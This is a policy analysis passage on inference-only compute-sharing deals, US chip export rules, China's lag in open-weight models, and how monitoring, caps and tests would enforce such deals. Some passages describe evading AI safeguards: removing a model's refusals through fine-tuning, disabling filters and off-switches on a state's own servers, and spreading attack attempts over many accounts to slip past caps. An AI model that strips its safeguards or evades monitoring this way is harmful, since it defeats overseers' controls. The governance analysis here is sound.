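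But the opponents combined dangers from training with dangers from inference, which an inference-only arrangement would separate. In an April letter to the Commerce Department, ARI wrote that the H20 was critical for "reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and synthetic data generation". Only test-time compute is inference in the sense of running a finished model. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training, and synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Moolenaar's main example, that H20s directly enabled DeepSeek-R1, is also about producing a new model. If a recipient keeps a promise not to train, these dangers largely disappear, and so does the danger that it trains on the chips directly. The recipient could still use the chips for longer reasoning, more attempts and wider military use of the models it has. None of the letters estimates how much of the total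 danger would remain.

The dispute was soon out of date, because Trump later approved sales of the H200, which is good at training as well. By 2026, American policy no longer tried to sell China chips for inference while withholding chips for training. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Its conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the cap would initially allow 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. Based on the production estimates it cites, Chinese companies would need one and a half to four years to make that much computing power themselves.

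### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The usual way to measure China's lag is to compare open-weight models with closed ones, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches an open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best model overall on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, at 368.

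When Moonshot released the weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time. The lag drops with each strong release and then rises by a day every day, so a single measurement can overstate or understate the usual lag. Among the earlier models that Raschka measured on the day of release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Averages vary less, and Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using its own index of many benchmarks, and at four months for early 2026.

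*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, uses METR's measurements of task length to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla calculates that if the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, this lag means they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If task lengths doubled every 3.9 months, the rate Mozilla gives for open models, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.2. The difference in what the two sides can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

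The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

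| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, at release of the weights (Raschka) | November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| General index, current (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| General index, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated network attack (AISI) | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
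| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the tasks used. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's long network attack than on its short tasks. Frontier models also improve unevenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July figure did not show whether open-weight models would match them. These jumps may be why Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

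The choice of benchmarks matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. An old benchmark is too easy to separate the leading models, and a new one may be so hard that every older model fails it.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company used a model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese company released its own immediately, a three-month lag between releases would be a six-month lag between the companies' best systems. Chinese companies may also hold back models, so the actual lag between the best systems is unknown. The comparison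 between unreleased systems is what matters to a supplier worried about what a rival state could do with AI.

A lag of half a year does not keep a dangerous capability out of reach for long. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

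### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can train on chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in another country over the internet. American controls did not cover this until November 2026. The practice became a scandal when reports appeared about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers in this way.

The Commerce Department filed BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Operators that already serve such customers have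 90 days to get a licence, and BIS decides case by case. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned companies, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to divert them. BIS says in its press release that it aims to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips.

The rule's summary mentions only training, but the reasons given later cover the "training or running" of advanced models, since running them could also help with weapons, espionage and disinformation. The United States, a likely supplier of shared compute, has therefore moved towards restricting both uses rather than sharing compute for inference and withholding it for training. The rule does make an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. BIS is evidently willing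 to treat some uses differently, but it has included general-purpose inference among the uses it restricts.

The threshold is high for a rule intended to hinder training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold is around 750 H100s. At full speed, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft treaty's limit, in about 15 days, and 10^26 in more than four years. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough compute for a frontier training run, but allows much more training than the MIRI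 draft would.

Rhodium Group modelled future ratios of the computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio in 2027 would be 12 instead of 6. By 2030 it would be 17 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027, then fall by 2030 to 5 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly or 3 if it grows fast. Chinese chipmaking thus affects the 2030 ratio about as much as American policy does. This rented access would resemble the monitored compute in some sharing proposals, except that customers could train on it.

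Some observers expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a forecast of up to nine months. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), an AFP report, cites experts who think that tighter controls limit access to chips for now but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. A rough calculation makes nine months plausible. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, doubling the ratio of training compute adds about 4.6 months to the lag, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months for early 2026. This assumes that Chinese training runs shrink in proportion to China's total computing power. No measurement can test the forecast yet. Raschka's figure dates from 17 days after Commerce filed the rule, too soon for the rule to have affected a finished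 model.

The rule also does not stop American-owned data centres from renting capacity to companies that run Chinese open-weight models for customers around the world, a practice described in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026). At least 16 providers with headquarters outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. This lets Chinese developers reach foreign users whom they lack the chips to serve themselves.

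### What can a country that trains show about one that cannot?

Chinese developers got the chips to train their models in several ways. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia sold legally. Other companies rented chips abroad. Rhodium Group treats smuggling and unregulated remote access as back doors that Washington must close before any coherent policy can work. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei violated the controls by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips). A three-month lag therefore shows how closely a country can follow the leader with less training compute, but not how closely it could follow with none.

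Chinese developers have also learned from American models. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce them. This can be very effective, as Yue and colleagues found for a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The developer benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model, and can repeat the process whenever a better one is released. China's lag is therefore short partly because American companies sell access to their models so freely.

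A recipient barred from training can ask a stronger model for answers if the supplier lets it, but it cannot train its own model on them. Allowing a small amount of training would change this. For example, the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would let a compliant state train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 340 billion tokens, or 17 million worked answers of 20,000 tokens each, which is enough for distillation on a considerable scale.

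The size of China's lag suggests that such confounders matter. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the computing power used in training runs differed by the same factor of 7.2, and algorithms improved sixfold a year on both sides, China would be about 13 months behind. The measured lag is three to seven months. Distillation, published research and a heavier concentration of Chinese computing power on a few training runs could explain part of the difference. The sixfold rate is also very uncertain, and the ratio for training may be well below 7.2 because American companies use a large share of their chips to serve customers.

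The lag also doesn't clearly track the chip controls. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though export controls don't limit which chips Amazon can buy. Talent, priorities and the decision to release weights evidently matter too.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the record proves chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapted their algorithms and a grey market grew beyond regulators' control. The House Select Committee on the CCP traces China's lagging models, weaker chips and dependence on foreign cloud computing to weaknesses in its chipmaking equipment. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips, and its researchers have attributed gaps in a model's knowledge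 to a lack of training compute. A lag of a few months is consistent with both Chatham House's view and the view that hardware limits hold Chinese developers back. The controls may have slowed those developers without stopping them, and nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited chips.

A lag that grew to nine months would be just as hard to interpret. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation and the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software alongside the export controls. If American companies block distillation while Washington cuts off rented chips, Chinese developers will lose two sources of progress at the same time. The November rule also reduces inference as well as training, so Chinese developers would have less computing power to serve users, generate practice data and let their models reason for longer.

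The record shows more about how reliable the supplier is. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again as part of a trade negotiation, approved sales of a chip with six times the H20's processing power, and then restricted rented access to chips. A state deciding whether to give up training in return for inference compute would have reason to doubt that the supply would last, and to build its own chips as insurance, as China is doing.

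Countries that train no large models and rent American chips to run Chinese ones may be a closer parallel to a recipient that can use compute only for inference. There are many such countries, and they are about three months behind the public frontier on general tasks and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. They stay that close only while others keep training strong models and releasing the weights.

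## Which terms of an arrangement would decide whether a gap lasts?

A country that runs Chinese open-weight models on rented American chips is only as far behind the frontier as the latest of those models. An inference-only agreement could determine the size of that gap by naming the models that may run on the shared chips.

### The permitted model

If the recipient may run the supplier's current model, there is no gap in the model itself, because both sides get the same answers from the same number of tokens. The supplier keeps an advantage only in the number of chips and in any stronger model it has not released. It would probably offer access as a service from its own data centres, where it can refuse dangerous requests and cut the recipient off. A recipient that held the weights could keep using them after the agreement collapsed.

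If the recipient may instead run each new open-weight release, the gap depends on what other developers publish. In 2026 that gap was about three to seven months, and neither party controls its length. The supplier could ask for a delay, such as allowing only models at least a year old on the shared chips, but the recipient could still download newer models and run them on its own chips.

If the arrangement covers only a frozen list of models that existed when it began, the gap grows for as long as the supplier keeps training. The MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) comes close to such a list, although it stops suppliers as well as recipients from training large models. A frozen list fixes only the weights, so the recipient can still write better scaffolds and stricter checkers. The draft allows for this by having its technical body watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI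 perform much better on some critical test.

### Many users or a few hard tasks

The size of the allotment also matters. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. Equivalently, they could run the same number of tasks 100 times more slowly. But unlike training compute, inference compute can be increased for only some tasks. Ord gives the example of a user who applies 1,000 times more compute to a hard mathematics problem than to a simple one.

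Suppose the allotment is 10,000 H100s and the recipient runs a model with 100 billion weights. At two operations per weight, each token requires 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so one chip at full speed can process a routine request of 2,000 tokens in 0.4 seconds.

| Tokens per task | Chip time per task | Tasks per day if the fleet did nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a routine request) | 0.4 seconds | 2.2 billion |
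| 200,000 | 40 seconds | 22 million |
| 20 million | 67 minutes | 216,000 |
| 200 million | 11 hours | 21,600 |

Real services run their chips well below full speed, which would lower all the daily totals. If each person makes 20 routine requests a day, the fleet can serve 108 million people, or about one million if every request takes 100 times as many tokens.

The recipient could also do both. If it set aside 1% of the fleet for its hardest problems, it could complete 216 tasks of 200 million tokens every day and still serve 107 million people with the rest. If the supplier then halved the allotment, the recipient could keep completing those 216 tasks by raising their share to 2%, and ordinary users would bear nearly the whole cut. The size of the allotment therefore determines how widely a country can use AI, but has little effect on how well it can do at the few things it cares about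 most.

### When being ahead is no protection

A supplier that only wants to stay ahead overall might accept this, but it is a serious problem for one that fears a particular misuse. Ord's example is someone who wants information for making chemical or biological weapons and needs high performance on only a small number of tasks. Such a person can use a great deal of inference on each task, so more models become good enough.

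Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, 29 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. If each token takes as much compute as in the example above, 29 attempts of 100 million tokens each would use less than 0.1% of what the 10,000 chips can do in a day. The 16 H100s that an owner may keep undeclared under the MIRI draft could do the same work in about ten hours at full speed, or in four days at a tenth of that speed. Any allotment large enough to be worth having would allow this.

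The supplier's best models would still be far more reliable at the same attack, but that helps a victim only if the supplier has used its lead to repair the weaknesses first. This kind of danger depends on how the recipient's best effort compares with the difficulty of the task, not on the supplier's own ability.

Ord also thinks that inference scaling makes stolen weights less valuable to anyone who wants to use them widely. If running a model accounts for most of its cost, a thief still has to pay nearly the full cost. For the same reason, Ord expects open-weight models to be somewhat less beneficial and somewhat less dangerous. A sharing agreement weakens this argument because it supplies the inference compute that a thief would otherwise have to buy. A recipient with a large allotment could run stolen or newly published weights across its whole economy, so a supplier has more reason to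 guard its own weights as it gives away more inference compute.

### Three years with a frozen model and a renewed one

A simple calculation shows how these terms work together over time. Let one order of magnitude of training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, be the unit of progress. The question is how far the recipient's best effort on a task falls short of what the supplier's newest model does at its ordinary level of spending. The shortfall is

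G = D − min(B, P) / m,

where D is how far the recipient's model trails the supplier's newest one, B is how much extra inference compute the recipient can afford on the task, P is the amount at which its model reaches a plateau, and m is the exchange rate. All but m are in orders of magnitude. If G is zero or less, the recipient has caught up.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The supplier's models improve by one order of magnitude a year, so one order corresponds to 12 months.
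- The recipient's model is six months behind at the start. A frozen model then stays as it is, while a renewed one is always six months behind.
- On tasks with answers that are costly to check, the recipient can at first spend 10 times the supplier's ordinary amount. The exchange rate is 1.5, and extra inference stops helping at 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times the ordinary amount.
- On a few important tasks with answers that are cheap to check, the recipient can at first spend 100,000 times the ordinary amount. The exchange rate is 2 and the plateau comes at six orders of magnitude.
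- The cost of running a given model halves every year, through newer chips and better software. The much faster price falls that researchers have measured come largely from new models, which the renewed case already includes.

The exchange rates and plateaus roughly follow Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates, and 100,000 is the multiple Ord uses for a small number of important tasks. The other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. The table gives the shortfall in months of the supplier's progress.

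| Case | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, equal spending | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| Frozen model, extra inference, costly to check | none | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| Frozen model, extra inference, cheap to check | none | none | none | 7 |
| Renewed model, equal spending | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Renewed model, extra inference, either kind of task | none | none | none | none |

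Whether the model is renewed matters most. On tasks that are hard to check, renewal reduces the three-year shortfall from 30 months to none, and no other assumption changes it nearly as much within a plausible range. For a frozen model, the shortfall would be 24 months with an exchange rate of 1 instead of 1.5, and 33 months with a rate of 2. It would be 18 months if the supplier progressed half as fast, and 36 if it progressed twice as fast. The cost of inference hardly matters. The shortfall would be 34 months if the cost didn't fall at all, and still 30 if it fell tenfold every year, because by then the model has plateaued and more compute doesn't help.

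The second factor is the plateau, which limits how much of the supplier's progress extra inference can make up for. The limit is one year on tasks that are hard to check and nearly three years on tasks that are easy to check. On the easily checked tasks, a recipient with a frozen model would keep pace with the supplier's ordinary performance for two years and four months.

To preserve a gap, the delay before the recipient gets newer models therefore has to be longer than the progress that extra inference can replace. If the recipient always got models two years behind the frontier, it would stay about a year behind on tasks that are hard to check, but would not be behind at all on a few important tasks that are easy to check.

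The two cases differ even more for a fixed danger threshold. A renewed model eventually passes any threshold the supplier's models pass, while a frozen model has a limit, though a high one. In this example, on tasks that are hard to check, the frozen model can at best match what the supplier's models will do at ordinary spending six months after the agreement starts. On tasks that are easy to check, it can match what they will do after two and a half years.

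This calculation greatly simplifies real progress. A single exchange rate doesn't account for tasks that the older model can never do, however much compute it uses, and a good new scaffold could quickly raise the plateau. The calculation also assumes that both sides benefit equally from the same amount of extra compute. AISI found that newer models gain more from large amounts of compute on long tasks, so the rows for equal compute probably understate the gap on those tasks.

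### Caps on inference

If extra inference lets the recipient nearly catch up, the obvious remedy is to limit it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference compute in any measure of a model's performance, and suggests that users who need heavy inference may have to turn to cloud providers, which can check who their customers are. Ord expects such checks to become less effective as more companies supply inference and spread it over many sites. Whether the checks work depends on the scale of use. A national AI service needs large data centres that a supplier can monitor, whereas 29 attempts at one attack need only 16 chips.

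Cloud companies already limit how fast each customer may use a model, but those limits are far too generous to preserve a capability gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest up to 10 million. Most tokens in an agent run are input. A customer could feed in 100 million tokens in ten minutes at the higher limit and in 2.3 days at the lower one.

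A cap on tokens per task would have to be much tighter, and it would restrict ordinary work. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million might have prevented it. But the usual budget for the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro goes up to 16 million, so the same cap would stop a recipient's programmers from using AI for some of their normal work.

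A cap also needs a definition of a task. Repeated attempts at a problem don't depend on one another, so a hundred accounts can make one attempt each without any of them looking unusual. A company can try to detect such groups among its customers, but a government that hands out the accounts can create as many as it likes.

### Tests that trigger a restriction

Ord would rely less on training compute and more on testing what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU's AI Act permits this but California's recent AI safety law does not. Alternatively, Ord suggests adding a second, lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models with later training that equips them for heavy inference. This would make the rule more complicated and less clear, and clarity is its main advantage.

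The parties to a sharing agreement could test each model before allowing it onto the shared chips and exclude any that show a dangerous capability. For the tests to be useful, the testers would have to spend as much as a recipient could. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten runs show only that the true success rate is below about 26%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. At AISI's estimate of $85 for one long attack run with a leading model, those runs would cost about $25,000, which a government could easily afford. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon is much harder, because nobody can try out the results.

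The tests would also need to allow for later improvement, because a model that passes at the start could fail later without any change to its weights. In the three-year calculation, a frozen model can eventually do easily checked tasks that the supplier's own models will not be able to do at ordinary cost for another two and a half years.

A failed test helps only if the parties can act on it. A supplier that hosts the model can withdraw it the same day. If the recipient has the weights, the supplier can only threaten to take back the chips.

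### Revision and limits on research

The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years. In the calculation above, a frozen model's shortfall grows from zero to 30 months in that time. The head of the draft's technical body may also immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto. Other states may suggest amendments but can't vote on them, so a recipient would be accepting terms that two other governments can tighten at any time.

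Scher and colleagues restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise undo any fixed limit on compute. They worry most about breakthroughs that might come with little warning, including methods that make much better use of inference. Their draft is ambiguous about whether the restrictions cover scaffolds. The commentary on restricted research includes algorithms for inference, but the definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. A scaffold doesn't change the weights either, however much it raises a model's scores.

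Even a clear ban on writing scaffolds would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think states can track frontier training research because few people do it, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Writing a scaffold takes ordinary programming skill and access to a model, so inspectors would have to watch a group closer in size to the second, along with the AI agents that can now do the same work.

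### What a capable state can evade

Samar Ansari, who works on computing at the University of Chester, published two reviews of enforcement technology in 2026. *Beyond Training*, from September, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen of them use technology that large AI companies already sell. Ansari also assesses how well each mechanism would work against different opponents.

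| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with the resources of a state | 3 |
| A state that runs the model itself | 0 |

Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a state that runs the model itself. Usage records, content filters and off-switches work through the provider's platform, and here the state is the provider. Ansari gives partial credit to the other three: secure hardware that attests which model is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's reasoning and tool use, and rate limits.

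These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated how ready seven of the mechanisms are to use and agreed on five, but did not rate how well they withstand a state. Ansari also judges the mechanisms one at a time, mostly as commercial products, and leaves out what an inspector in the building could add. Still, there is a convincing reason for the poor result, because an operator can switch off a filter that runs on its own machines.

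If the recipient holds the weights, it may also be able to remove the model's refusals. Ansari cites work showing that further training can disable safeguards. For a model with 100 billion weights, training on ten million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what anyone could use without asking permission under the MIRI draft. An agreement that banned all training would at least make such training a violation.

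*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the earlier review, covers controls on chips and the sites that house them. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters and hardware off-switches, are the least mature. The review cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Inspectors can already count chips and check the cables between them, but they can less easily tell what a model is working on. Inference hardware can also contribute to training, so an agreement would need a separate check for that use.

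*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that monitoring inference is difficult because the monitors have to know about every copy of a model. The paper's most promising answer is to secure the weights so that they never leave a particular data centre, and to watch it closely. Under a sharing agreement, the supplier, or a body both sides trust, should therefore run the machines. The recipient would then be a user in Ansari's terms, against whom three mechanisms are adequate instead of none. That is a modest improvement, but the host could also take the model away. This arrangement can't work for open weights, which the recipient can copy from the internet.

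### What tighter terms cost the recipient

Each of these remedies makes the offer less attractive. A supplier that hosts the model and monitors its use can read what the recipient's officials, companies and citizens ask. Ansari compares the legal problem to communications surveillance. Remote off-switches would let a foreign power shut down a service that hospitals, banks and government offices had come to depend on, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. US policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly since 2025, which is unlikely to reassure them.

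How much a recipient loses by keeping a frozen model depends on what it wants the model for. For routine medical advice or form-filling, an old model may be good enough for years, and a large allotment would let the whole country use it. For science, software and defence, it would soon be obsolete. By the end of the three-year example, a recipient that kept its promise would have a model 42 months behind the frontier. If developers were still publishing open weights with a lag of about six months, a state outside the agreement could run much better models on whatever chips it could find. At an exchange rate of 1.5, the recipient would need about 32,000 times as much inference to make up the 36-month difference. That is far beyond the assumed plateau on tasks that are hard to check, so a larger allotment could not compensate for the older model.

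A freeze is therefore stable only if the alternatives get no better, so others must also stop releasing stronger open-weight models. The MIRI draft would ensure this by stopping nearly everyone from training them, including the suppliers. If an agreement let the supplier keep training, the supplier would have to offer newer models from time to time. Cooperation in Stafford and Trager's model likewise depends on the leader continuing to share.

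The right terms also depend on what the supplier fears. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival in general, it could renew the recipient's model after a long delay and accept that the recipient will match it on some important problems. If it mainly fears one kind of weapon, it might do better to host a fairly recent model, refuse the dangerous requests and be generous with everything else. This would give the recipient more of what it wants, but it would give up most of the gap in general ability. The supplier would also have to rely on refusals and monitoring to stop a determined state, and only three of the twenty mechanisms that Ansari examined are adequate for that.
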